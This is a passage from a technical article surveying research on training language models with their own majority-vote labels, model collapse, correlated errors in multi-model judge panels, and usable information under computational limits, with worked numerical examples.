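| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.1% | 27.7% |

On AIME 2024, this is a rise from about 4 correct answers out of 30 to about 12. GPQA questions have four options, so the model was barely better than guessing on that test, and its votes gave little useful training signal. Training on one test also raised the model's scores on others, so it wasn't only memorising its most common answers. On MATH-500, it did almost as well as a copy trained on the correct answers to the same questions. A much stronger model, Qwen3-8B with long reasoning switched on, went from 72.5% to 82.5% on AIME 2024.

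Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, later ran the method on five models and six tests. They scored the final model from each run, not the best one during training. Accuracy rose in 23 of the 30 combinations and fell in four. Training collapsed before the end in the other three.

### Beating the starting model's own vote

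A trained model can outperform the starting model's majority vote, even though that vote supplies the first labels. On every test, a single attempt by Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training was right more often than the starting model's majority vote over 64 attempts. In a similar comparison on AMC, using votes over 16 attempts, a smaller model had a lead of more than 20 points.

A model trained on its own majority vote can become more accurate than that vote because practice on one question can help with another. Suppose the vote is right on 60 of 100 algebra questions. On each of the other 40, the model finds the right answer 20% of the time, but a sign error leads it to the same wrong answer 25% of the time. Training on the 60 correct labels makes it more careful with signs, which raises its success rate on the other 40 to 30% and cuts the wrong answer to 15%. The next vote is then likely to be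 right on all 100. This works only if training on the 60 correct labels reduces sign errors on the other 40 questions faster than the 40 wrong labels reinforce them.

Wang and colleagues found both gains and losses of this kind. On MATH-500, a Llama model ended up solving about 90% of the questions its first vote had got right, plus some the vote had missed.

Part of the improvement probably came from the model learning to finish its answers within the token limit. When Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 into five levels of difficulty, the smaller model started at 25.9% on the easiest questions and 22.3% on the hardest. If difficulty had been the main obstacle, the gap would have been much larger. Its attempts at the easiest questions averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072, so many may have reached the limit before they were finished. After training, they averaged 624 tokens and 71.2%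 were right. On the hardest questions, accuracy rose only to 39.2%.

*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) reports considerable gains from rewarding only the format and length of an answer, without using votes or correct answers. It reports gains even on tests published after the model's release.

A Qwen model could often complete MATH-500 questions from memory, so AIME 2025 is a fairer test of the Qwen2.5 models, which came out the year before it. In Wang and colleagues' runs, the 7-billion-parameter version's score on AIME 2025 rose from 6.1% to 17.4%, or about three more questions out of 30. The method can therefore help on new questions, but the gain is smaller than in the headline results.

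### Wrong labels, mostly correct rewards

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's first majority votes on AIME 2024 were right for only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the rewards matched those that correct labels would have given. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit".

Suppose the right answer is 12. In ten attempts, the model answers 12 once, 7 twice and seven other wrong numbers once each. The pseudo-label is 7, so two wrong attempts get a reward and the right one doesn't. The other seven wrong attempts get nothing, so seven of the ten rewards are correct. Whenever the pseudo-label is wrong, the share of incorrect rewards equals the pseudo-label's share of attempts plus the right answer's share. For the AIME figures to fit, this sum must have averaged about 13% on the mislabeled questions (63% × 13% is about 8%). The model's mistakes were very scattered, and its most common answer made up only 16.6%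 of attempts on average.

The 92% is less impressive than it sounds. If a model solves 12.9% of the questions, a rule that gives every attempt a zero is right 87% of the time and teaches the model nothing. In the example, both rewarded attempts are wrong. The training method also compares each reward with the others for the same question, which gives each of these two attempts four times the weight of an unrewarded one. Training therefore makes the answer 7 more likely and 12 less likely. When mistakes are scattered, most of the rewards are correct even if the label is wrong, but training on that question still pushes the model toward a wrong answer.

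Training a model on wrong labels can still improve its answers to other questions. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trained a model on 32 questions chosen because its majority answers to them were wrong. One or two of the majority answers were correct in the early steps, and none were after 100 steps. The model's scores on AIME 2024 and AMC still rose. It must have learned something other than correct answers, perhaps to give its most probable answer more consistently, which would raise its score wherever that answer is right.

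Training stops helping when the rewards are too inaccurate. *Reasoning or Memorization?* reports that on newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards steadily improved performance, random rewards improved it little or not at all, and inverted rewards made it collapse quickly.

### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues use the term *sharpening* for any process that shifts a model's probability towards the answers it already rates most highly. Sharpening adds no information, so it doesn't violate the data processing inequality, but it reduces the computation needed to extract the model's hidden knowledge.

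Such knowledge is hard to reach because a language model can't easily find its most probable answer. It can easily compute the probability of a finished answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, but the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length. Huang and colleagues prove that finding the most probable one is NP-hard in the worst case. Lowering the temperature doesn't solve this problem, because the model still chooses one token at a time, as ChessFormer did with characters.

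An approach that takes less computation is to draw N answers and keep the one with the highest probability. Huang and colleagues tried this with 50 answers per question on six tasks and seven models, and it often did better than picking the most probable token at every step. They then trained some of the models on the answers they had kept. Accuracy in ordinary use improved too, so a single attempt now achieved some of the gain that had taken 50. Similarly, a pupil who works out 7 × 8 by repeated addition and then memorises 56 can immediately recall an answer that already followed from what the pupil knew.

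A good answer can be selected only if the model generates it. An answer with a 2% chance per attempt appears at least once in 50 attempts 64% of the time, but one with a 0.1% chance appears only 5% of the time. Huang and colleagues prove that training on selected samples requires more samples as this probability falls, although a method that deliberately explores unlikely answers can sometimes do better. The model must also tend to rate correct answers above wrong ones. In one check by Huang and colleagues, a small model's correct answers to maths questions tended to have higher probabilities than its wrong ones, but this may not hold for every model and subject.

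A majority vote rates answers by how often they come up, adding together all the different ways of reaching the same result. He and colleagues worked out how training on such votes changes a model. Let p be the share of attempts that give the majority answer. If training in one round went as far as it could, the new share would be

p × e^(1/β) / [p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p]

where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its previous version. The formula multiplies the odds on the majority answer by the same factor, e^(1/β), in every round. Real training takes smaller steps in the same direction.

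With a factor of 2, if the model starts out answering a yes/no question correctly 60% of the time, the odds of a correct answer start at 1.5 to 1 and rise to 3, 6, 12 and then 24 to 1. If it starts out correct 40% of the time, the odds of the wrong answer rise in the same way.

| Rounds of training | Success rate, starting at 60% | Success rate, starting at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% |
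| 2 | 86% | 14% |
| 3 | 92% | 8% |
| 4 | 96% | 4% |

He and colleagues prove that if the majority answer never changes and every training step increases its share, the model ends up giving that answer every time. Suppose the model starts with 60% accuracy on 70 of 100 questions and 40% on the other 30. Its average accuracy then rises from 54% to 70%, even though it gets worse on those 30 questions. A majority vote over unlimited samples from the starting model would also have scored 70%. Sharpening the answers to each question separately can't exceed that score, so any further gain has to come from training on some questions improving the answers to others.

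### Sampling error and wrong favourites

Wang and colleagues split the errors in the pseudo-labels into two parts. Suppose again that every question is yes/no, and let the model's *favourite* be the answer it would give most often over unlimited attempts. A vote of m attempts can be wrong because the favourite is wrong, or because the favourite is right but happened to lose. Let B be 1 if the favourite is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let V be the probability that the favourite loses the vote. Then

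probability of a wrong label = B + (1 − 2B)V

The label is right with probability V when the favourite is right, and with probability 1 − V when the favourite is wrong, because the label is then right only if the favourite loses the vote by chance.

If the success rate is γ away from one half, the favourite loses only when the sample is off by at least γ. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, limits how often that happens:

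V ≤ exp(−2mγ²)

Success rates of 0.6 and 0.4 both have a γ of 0.1, so the bound is exp(−0.02m) for both. The table compares this bound with the exact error rates.

| Attempts per vote | Limit on V | Wrong label, success rate 0.6 | Wrong label, success rate 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 40% | 60% |
| 11 | 80% | 25% | 75% |
| 101 | 13% | 2% | 98% |
| 301 | 0.2% | 0.02% | 99.98% |

The limit is loose for small votes but shrinks exponentially. The error rates are the same as for Condorcet's juries.

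Let α be the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer is wrong. If the success rate on every question is at least γ away from one half, the share of wrong labels after m attempts per question differs from α by at most exp(−2mγ²). For example, if the success rate is 0.6 on 70 questions and 0.4 on 30, then 46% of labels are wrong with one attempt per question, 40% with 11 and 31% with 101. The share never falls below 30%, however many attempts the model makes.

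Most maths questions have many possible answers, so the right answer can still be the most common one at a success rate of 0.4, just as the best chess move can be when errors are scattered. The split into two sources of error still applies to these questions, but the formula for yes/no questions doesn't.

Nobody can measure α from the votes alone, because the most common answer can be wrong even when agreement is strong. Wang and colleagues give an extreme example from AIME 2025, where a small Qwen model started at 0.8% accuracy and almost all of its pseudo-labels were wrong. During training, its attempts came to agree almost completely, while its accuracy fell to zero.

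Their own method therefore deals only with sampling error. It makes smaller updates when the vote is close, and it trains the model on its old attempts again if the model drifts away from an answer that was once unanimous. The method matched or beat the best of three earlier methods in 24 of the 30 combinations, but the two weakest models still collapsed on AIME 2025.

### Gains that rise and then fall

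If the method worked indefinitely, developers could give a model an endless supply of unanswered questions and let it improve. A team including He and Zuo tested this by training a small Qwen3 model on about 17,000 maths problems. At first, training on majority votes worked at least as well as training on correct answers. Later, accuracy on new questions fell, even though the model's attempts agreed with each other more and more. The researchers tried different temperatures, batch sizes and numbers of attempts, but almost every setting eventually led to a decline. With the most stable combination, the model collapsed after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

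They also tested other rewards that a model can calculate for itself, and some failed faster. One was the probability of the whole response. Every extra token lowers that probability, so the model learned to write responses that were too short. Two others measured certainty averaged over the tokens, and the model learned to repeat itself, because repeated text is easy to predict. Voting held up better, probably because it depends only on the final answer, which gives the model fewer ways to exploit it.

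To see how training affected individual questions, He and colleagues trained the model on 25 of them, one at a time, with a reward for certainty. The model's most likely answer went from wrong to right on two questions and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, its most likely answer stayed the same and became more probable.

How long a model lasts before it collapses seems to predict how much it gains from ordinary training with correct answers. Across seven models, those that lasted longer gained more. With settings chosen to speed things up, they lasted between 14 and 195 steps. He et al. recommend this test as a way to choose a model that takes little compute and needs no correct answers. But they define collapse as the step at which fewer than 1% of rewards match those that correct answers would give, so measuring it requires correct answers.

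### Which questions got better

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked three models' performance on each question in two tests. The models already solved 44.5% of the questions reliably before training. They learned to solve only another 0.7%, and their performance got substantially worse on 21.6%. Lin and colleagues conclude that the gains in average accuracy are "largely an illusion of learning".

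The definitions exaggerate the contrast between gains and losses. "Learned" means the success rate rose from below 15% to at least 50%, while "degraded" means it started at 50% or more and fell by over 20 points. A question that rises from 20% to 90% therefore doesn't count as learned (it falls under "marginal stable"), but one that falls from 90% to 20% counts as degraded. So the figures don't show that losses outnumber gains by 31 to 1, though they are good evidence that the models rarely learn to solve questions they almost always got wrong.

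The damage also depends heavily on the model. These are the results for MATH-500:

| Model | Learned | Degraded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.2% | 53.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.6% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.4% | 0.8% |

The question-by-question figures for Llama are hard to reconcile with its overall score. Lin and colleagues report that its degraded questions lost 63 points on average, which by itself would lower average accuracy by 34 points, and that only the newly learned 0.2% of questions gained anything. Yet the model's score on the same test rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. They say the average masks the damage, but a net loss of that size would have lowered the average. The two sets of figures may not measure quite the same thing, since the question-by-question figures come from attempts during training and the score from separate attempts. Even so, the reported 53.8% share of degraded questions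 needs checking.

The order of events is more convincing evidence. On questions the Llama model ended up getting wrong, the right answer won about 58% of the votes early in training and almost none by the final third. In between, the winner kept changing. Once a wrong answer had taken over, the right one rarely won again, because an answer that loses the vote gets no reward.

Lin and colleagues use these changes of winner as a warning sign, which can be detected without an answer key. While the winner keeps changing, their method reduces the rewards and gives a small reward to any runner-up with at least a quarter of the attempts. Once a contested question has settled on one answer, the method skips most further training on that question. The method raised Qwen2.5-7B's average over four tests from 42.3% to 45.5%. It works best when the model initially solves between 30% and 70% of the questions.

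### Small sets of questions and outside checks

The number of training problems strongly affects whether the model collapses. He and colleagues trained the same model for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. It stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. Repeated runs with 32 and 512 problems gave the same results. Training on 32 problems also moved the model's outputs only about half as far from the original model's as training on 512 did. He and colleagues think that a model can settle on answers to a few problems without changing how it approaches everything else, while hundreds of problems force a general change.

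That would explain why the method did well in Zuo and colleagues' tests, which mostly used small sets. But the two weakest models in Wang and colleagues' tests collapsed even on AIME 2025, which has only 30 questions. A model also needs to get enough of the questions right before training.

Several groups have tried to get better labels from the same attempts. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer as correct only when agreement is strong, and also trains the model away from answers that are probably wrong. *Beyond Majority Voting*, by Wu, Tan and colleagues, replaces the vote by taking one attempt for each different answer, having the model summarise the reasoning, and asking it to choose the most plausible. This raised Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2024 from 29.1% to 55.8%, 9.1 points higher than voting did. The method can select a correct answer that few attempts reach,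 provided the model can identify a good argument when comparing several.

An outside check can directly correct a wrong majority answer. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer gains votes in every round, and adds a separate tool that checks answers so that they no longer win on popularity alone. In Li and colleagues' terms, this opens the loop to new information. It requires a task whose answers can be checked, such as a calculation or a program that can be run.

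Sometimes the model can check its own answers. In the number puzzle Countdown, players combine given numbers to reach a target, and checking a solution is much easier than finding one. He and colleagues rewarded a small Qwen3 model according to its own judgments of its solutions, and its accuracy rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. A version without instruction training succeeded with one wording of the checking prompt and failed with another. In that version's runs, the rewards also became less accurate for a while, as the model found wrong solutions that passed its own checks, but their accuracy then recovered.

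### Model collapse

Training a model on its own output has a bad reputation because of *model collapse*, the decline that can occur when each generation of a model learns from text the previous one wrote. This can happen without voting. Suppose a word makes up one in every 1,000 words of the original text, and a model that has learned this exact frequency generates 1,000 words to train its successor. The word has a 37% chance of never appearing. If it doesn't appear, the successor won't learn to use it, and neither will any later generation. The frequencies of common words also change by chance, but rare words disappear first.

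*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists two further sources of error that build up over the generations. A model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and training may not find the best version of the model. The review considers collapse inevitable if every generation trains only on synthetic data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves this for normally distributed data, and argues that keeping as little as 1% real data changes the outcome.

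Both this process and majority voting make a model's output less varied, but for different reasons. In the first, rare words disappear by chance during sampling, so larger samples slow the loss. Voting removes rare answers by design, which is useful when they are mistakes. But when the model's most likely answer is wrong, a larger sample makes voting more likely to remove the right one, as the 0.4 question shows.

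*AI Cannibalism Can Be Good*, an essay on training new language models on the output of older ones, argues that the results on model collapse don't describe real training, because developers never throw away all their real data and continue with random model output alone. People also choose which outputs to publish, and they correct and comment on them. Choosing one output out of 1,024 can add up to ten bits of information (2¹⁰ = 1,024), and a comment that points out a mistake can add even more.

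Experiments and theory support the point about real data. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Entity Ranking under Iterative Synthetic Data Augmentation* (2026) summarises studies showing that collapse can be avoided if the original data stay in the training set and each generation's output is added to them, even as the real data shrink to a negligible share of the total. If each generation instead trains on only the original data and the newest output, training remains stable as long as the synthetic share is small enough.

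Filtering the model's output also helps. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which model output that passed a check was much better training data than unchecked output, and sometimes better than the full set of human-written examples.

*SynthSentry* (2026) points out that these remedies assume developers control the training loop, know which model produced the data, or have correct labels. A developer who collects text from the web may not even know which of it came from a model.

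## Panels of language models that make the same mistakes

When a language model votes on answers by generating several and trains on the winners, the wrong answers it gives most often keep winning. Models from other companies might tend to give different wrong answers, so developers often put the same question to several models and combine the answers, for example to grade another model's work. This helps less when the models often make the same mistakes.

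### How often two models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measures how often models make the same mistakes in two collections of multiple-choice answers. In one, from Stanford's Helm leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. In the other, from the model-sharing website Hugging Face, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. The rate there was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

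Some pairs of models were more alike than others. The table shows how much each feature of a pair adds to the rate, with the other measured features held fixed.

| Feature of the pair | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +2.2 points | +6.6 points |
| Same underlying design | no data | +7.6 points |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +13.5 points | +5.0 points |

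Models with the same developer or design tend to make the same mistakes because they often share much of their training data, and one may be a modified version of the other. For example, two of Meta's Llama models on Helm gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both missed.

The effect of accuracy is more surprising. A likely explanation is that weak models miss many easy questions through lapses, so their wrong answers are spread across the options, while accurate models mostly miss questions with one especially tempting wrong option. Accurate models may also prefer the wrong options closest to the truth, which would affect a vote in the same way.

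Choosing models from different companies is therefore only a partial remedy. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, each of the three pairs of models with the most strongly correlated errors came from two different companies. The highest correlation was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Fifteen models and 305 questions about Colombian law

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each.

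| | Share right | Questions right |
|---|---|---|
| Average model | 74.6% | 227 |
| Majority vote of all 15 | 84.3% | 257 |
| Best single model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 90.5% | 276 |
| At least one model right | 98.4% | 300 |

The vote beat 11 of the models and lost to the other four. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On 43 of the 48 questions the vote got wrong, at least one model had the right answer.

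Manrique and colleagues conclude that the collective "knows" the answer, though no unsupervised rule can recover it. The first claim is too strong, because random guesses would include the right answer slightly more often than the models' answers did. If 15 people who know nothing about law each guess at random among four options, the chance that at least one of them is right is 1 − 0.75¹⁵, or 98.7%.

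It is hard to tell which answer that is. Suppose there are ten questions on which the same 11 models choose B and the other four choose C, and B is right on eight of them. The votes are identical on all ten, so no rule that uses only the votes can tell the eight from the two. Such a rule does best by choosing B every time, which gets eight right. A rule could give more weight to the better models, and always following Gemini 3.1 Pro would have gained 19 questions overall. But identifying the better models requires an answer key or an assumption about their mistakes, such as independence, which doesn't hold here.

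The models' reasoning can contain useful information that a vote ignores. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, find the points where several written solutions diverge and have a model compare the next few steps on each side. This method scored about 3 points higher than a majority vote on four tests of mathematics and general knowledge. Where the majority was wrong and a minority right, it chose the right answer 65% of the time on school arithmetic and 82% on AMC competition questions. A vote scores zero on those cases by definition, so the 3-point average is the fairer measure. Yang and colleagues also trained the comparing model on examples with known answers, which adds outside information. An ordinary model acting as judge did no better overall than the vote.

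Some of the shared failures in the law test came from flaws in the test. Every model got the same five questions wrong. One depended on a document that the models didn't have, one was ambiguous and one concerned a disputed point of doctrine. In the other two, the right option was "both" or "none", which models tend to avoid. Another of the hardest questions had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

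### Nine judges worth two votes

By the variance formula for correlated guesses, n guesses with correlation ρ are worth as much as

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* applies this to nine models from seven developers. Each model read pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority opinion of 100 people served as the answer key. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. However many such judges join, they can't be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

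The panel scored 72.0%, and its best member scored 71.8%. Weighting the judges by their known accuracy raised the panel's score only to 72.2%. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have scored about 94%. On two similar tests, the panel scored 6.5 and 2.5 points below its best member.

Agreement among the judges was also weak evidence that they were right. They were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items and wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, almost every unanimous verdict would have been right.

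Ambiguities in the answer key alone don't seem to explain the judges' shared mistakes. People often disagree about such sentences, and the majority's reading isn't always the only defensible one, but even on the 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's score to 69.2%.

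### The floor for an endless panel

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) calculates how often an infinitely large panel still gets yes/no questions wrong if every model has the same error rate ε and every pair of models has the same correlation.

They give each model a score on each question:

score = √ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × V

U is the same for all the models and reflects how easy the question is for models in general. Each model has its own V. Both are random draws from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let Φ(x) be the probability that such a draw falls below x, and let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse of Φ, so 30% of draws fall below Φ⁻¹(0.3). A model gets the question wrong if its score is below Φ⁻¹(ε), so its overall error rate is ε.

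Once U is fixed, only the separate draws remain, and they are independent. An endless panel then behaves like Condorcet's jury: it is certain to be wrong if each model has more than a 50% chance of being wrong. Half of the models score below √ρ × U, so the panel fails when √ρ × U is less than Φ⁻¹(ε), or in other words when U is less than Φ⁻¹(ε)/√ρ. The probability of that is

floor = Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε)/√ρ)

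With ε at 0.3, Φ⁻¹(ε) is −0.524. If ρ is 0.5, dividing by √0.5 gives −0.742, and about 23% of standard normal draws fall below that. Even a very large panel therefore lowers the error rate only from 30% to about 23%.

| Correlation ρ | Floor if each model errs 30% of the time | Floor if each model errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | under 0.01% |
| 0.3 | 17% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 3.5% |
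| 0.8 | 28% | 7.6% |

Turkmen and colleagues prove that no other way of combining the answers does better under these assumptions.

It is easy to put the wrong correlation into the formula. ρ is the correlation between the models' hidden scores, which is higher than the correlation between their right and wrong marks. With ε at 0.3 and ρ at 0.5, two models are both wrong on about 16% of questions, and the correlation between their marks is only about 0.32. Using 0.32 as ρ would give a floor of 18% instead of 23%. (The vote-counting formula in the previous section uses the correlation between marks.)

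The assumptions held up well on a set of medical questions that Turkmen and colleagues put to 12 models. They fitted the correlations to pairs of models and then predicted how often one, two, three or more would get the same question wrong. The predictions were close to the actual counts.

### Questions that every model misses

The fit gets worse with more models. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics questions from MATH-500. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 questions, or 5.2%. Scores of the kind just described, fitted to the same models, predicted about 2.1%.

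Any rule that picks one of the models' answers gets those 17 questions wrong, so it can't be right more than 94.8% of the time. The best single model scored 83.6%, so such a rule could improve on it by at most about 11 points.

Chen also proves that correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often a larger group fails together. Suppose three models answer the same four yes/no questions. The table shows which models get each question wrong in two cases.

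| Question | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | all three | none |
| 2 | model 1 | models 1 and 2 |
| 3 | model 2 | models 1 and 3 |
| 4 | model 3 | models 2 and 3 |

In both cases, each model misses two questions and each pair misses exactly one together, so the individual error rates and pairwise correlations are the same. But the majority vote is right on three questions in case A and only one in case B. At least one model is right on three questions in case A and on all four in case B, so the best possible selection among the models' answers would score higher in case B, even though the majority vote does worse there.

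The simplest explanation for the extra joint failures is that every model gets a few of the same questions wrong. Suppose this happens on 5% of questions, and on the rest each model errs independently 20% of the time. Two models are then both wrong on 5% + 95% × 0.2², or 8.8% of questions. With ten models, the share they all get wrong is almost exactly 5%, and adding more models never brings it below that. Under the bell-curve assumptions, it would keep falling towards zero. A question with a mistake in its answer key would look just like one that every model gets wrong, and with only 17 such questions, a few mistakes in the key would matter.

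The format of a test also has a large effect on how many questions every model misses. Chen gave the same models 79 graduate-level science questions twice, once with multiple-choice options and once without. There was no question that every model missed with the options, but there were 10 without them. Lucky guesses probably explain much of the difference, as with the 15 people who know no law.

The answers alone can't reveal an error that all the models share, as Li and Cai showed for teachers, but a logical check can sometimes expose one. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) ask two models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share a mistake, even if no answer key is available. In the models' written answers, this test exposed 30% to 78%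 of the false claims that both accepted. The test misses shared errors when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

### Choosing members for what they add

Choosing a panel would be easy if the models' errors were independent, because the best panel of k models would be the k most accurate ones. Turkmen and colleagues use the data processing inequality to prove this. If a model is right 80% of the time, reversing a random third of its answers makes it right 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 60% of the time. A 60% model is therefore equivalent to an 80% model with noise added. Adding noise can't increase information, so replacing the better model with the worse one can't improve the panel.

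When models' errors are correlated, the most accurate models don't always make the best panel. Suppose model A is right 80% of the time, B always gives the same answer as A, and C and D are each right 75% of the time, independently of A and of each other. The three most accurate models are A, B and either C or D. In a majority vote, A and B always outvote the third model, so this panel is right 80% of the time. A panel of A, C and D is right 86% of the time.

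Turkmen and colleagues therefore choose members by the information each one adds. If the right answer is equally likely to be yes or no, and mistakes don't depend on which it is, a new member adds

its information about the right answer − the information its answers share with the panel's + the information its mistakes share with the panel's

The last term has a plus sign because a recognisable pattern of mistakes can help to identify the right answer. A panel of one model with 80% accuracy provides a simple check of the formula. A copy of that model has 0.28 bits of information about the right answer, shares 1 bit of answers with the panel and shares 0.72 bits of mistakes with it, so it adds 0.28 − 1 + 0.72 = 0 bits. An equally accurate model with independent errors adds 0.28 − 0.10 + 0 = 0.18 bits.

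On medical questions, the method chose five models out of 12, starting with the two most accurate, both from OpenAI, and then adding three weaker ones from other companies. This panel had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. On general-knowledge questions, the best panel of six had an error rate of 14.1%, compared with 14.9%. Choosing models only to avoid overlapping mistakes worked poorly, because it added much weaker models early on.

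Those gains are small. The most accurate medical model alone had an error rate of about 17%. Adding the next four models didn't lower it, and choosing the members more carefully lowered it by less than a percentage point. The method also used the correct answers to 80% of the questions to choose the members and to learn how to combine their answers.

Choosing models for diversity can work without an answer key. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by their replies to 100 open-ended prompts. They joined the replies of two models and measured how far a compression program could shrink the result. If two replies compress much better together than apart, they share a lot of structure. The researchers then subtracted what the replies' length and characters would predict. Pairs that were less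 alike by this measure tended to share fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests.

Tieman and Markou scored all 501,942 possible panels of five and compared the 200 most diverse with other panels whose members were just as accurate. In a majority vote, the diverse panels gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions instead of 12.7, and 72.4 right answers instead of 71.6. On the remaining questions, no three members agreed. They think the gain is modest partly because today's models leave so little diversity to choose from.

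Diversity is also worth less if it comes with lower accuracy. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

If each model accepts 20% of false claims and the correlation is 0.36, both accept 4% + 5.8%, or 9.8%, of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. But if the less similar partner accepts 25% of false claims instead of 20%, the figure is 9.5%, and most of the benefit is lost. Gorbett and colleagues found much the same with 15 real models, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdicts from its internal signals. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4%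 to 8.9%.

### When a panel beats its best member

When a panel of three models answers yes/no questions by majority vote, the other two members overrule the best member only when both disagree with it. The panel therefore beats its best member if the other two overrule its wrong answers more often than its right ones.

For independent errors, this gives a simple rule. If the best member is right with probability a and each of the others with probability b, the vote wins when

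[b/(1 − b)]² > a/(1 − a)

A member that is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1, so the other two each need odds of better than 3 to 1, which means being right more than 75% of the time. If the other two tend to make the same mistakes as each other, they have to be more accurate than that.

Real panels often fail this test. Chen tried all 455 possible panels of three from a pool of 15 models with very different abilities. On average, the vote scored 10 points below the panel's best member on a hard test and 2 points below it on a mixture of easier ones. Choosing a model for each question didn't help much. One program trained to do this scored 90.6%, compared with 90.1% for always using the best model. A language model given the same job sent every question to the best model.

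Mixed panels do better when their members are about equally good. Chen compared panels of three different models of similar accuracy with three attempts by the single best model. The correlation between errors was 0.42 for different models and 0.80 for repeated attempts. The mixed panels scored 2.7 points more on average on the hard test. On MATH-500, where different models' errors were more alike, the lead was 2 points and could have been due to chance.

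A panel can beat its best member even when it is equivalent to only a few independent votes. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 judges that checks labels for online shops. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, yet it was more accurate than any single judge. Correlations were 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a model from a new family helped more than adding another prompt for a model already on the panel.

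A vote can also be the sensible choice when it scores lower than the best member but nobody knows which member that is. On the Colombian questions, a model chosen at random would have scored 74.6% on average, almost 10 points less than the vote.

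## Information that a learner with limited computing power can use

Mutual information measures what a reader with unlimited computing power could work out. By that standard, the answer to a maths problem adds zero bits of information to the question. Real learners have limited computing power, so some researchers argue that the objection uses the wrong measure. They have proposed other measures, which processing the data can increase.

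### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start with a list V of the predictors that a reader may use. Each predictor looks at an input X and gives a probability to every possible answer Y. Its penalty is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the right answer, which is 0.15 bits for 90%, 1 bit for 50% and 3.3 bits for 10%. Write H_V(Y|X) for the lowest average penalty that any predictor in V can reach, and H_V(Y) for the lowest without seeing X. The *usable information* that X provides about Y is

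I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

The set of allowed predictors, V, must include predictors that ignore X, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

Suppose an army intercepts enemy messages that order either an attack or a retreat, equally often and in many different wordings. The messages are encrypted with RSA, a common encryption method, and the army knows the public key. With unlimited computing power, anyone could recover the text from the encrypted version, so both versions have one bit of mutual information with the order. But a reader who understands the language and can't break codes gets one bit from the text and practically none from the encrypted version. Decrypting a message therefore raises the usable information from about zero to one bit without adding any Shannon information.

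Usable information also depends on direction, whereas mutual information is symmetric. For example, two large primes provide far more usable information about their product than the product provides about them.

The choice of V matters a great deal. Suppose V contains every program that runs quickly. One of those programs has the enemy's private key written into it and decrypts each message instantly, so the encrypted messages count as fully usable, even though nobody knows how to find that program in a reasonable time. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes the general criticism that V limits the time it takes to make a prediction, but not the time it takes to find the predictor.

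### Three votes and a reader who sees one

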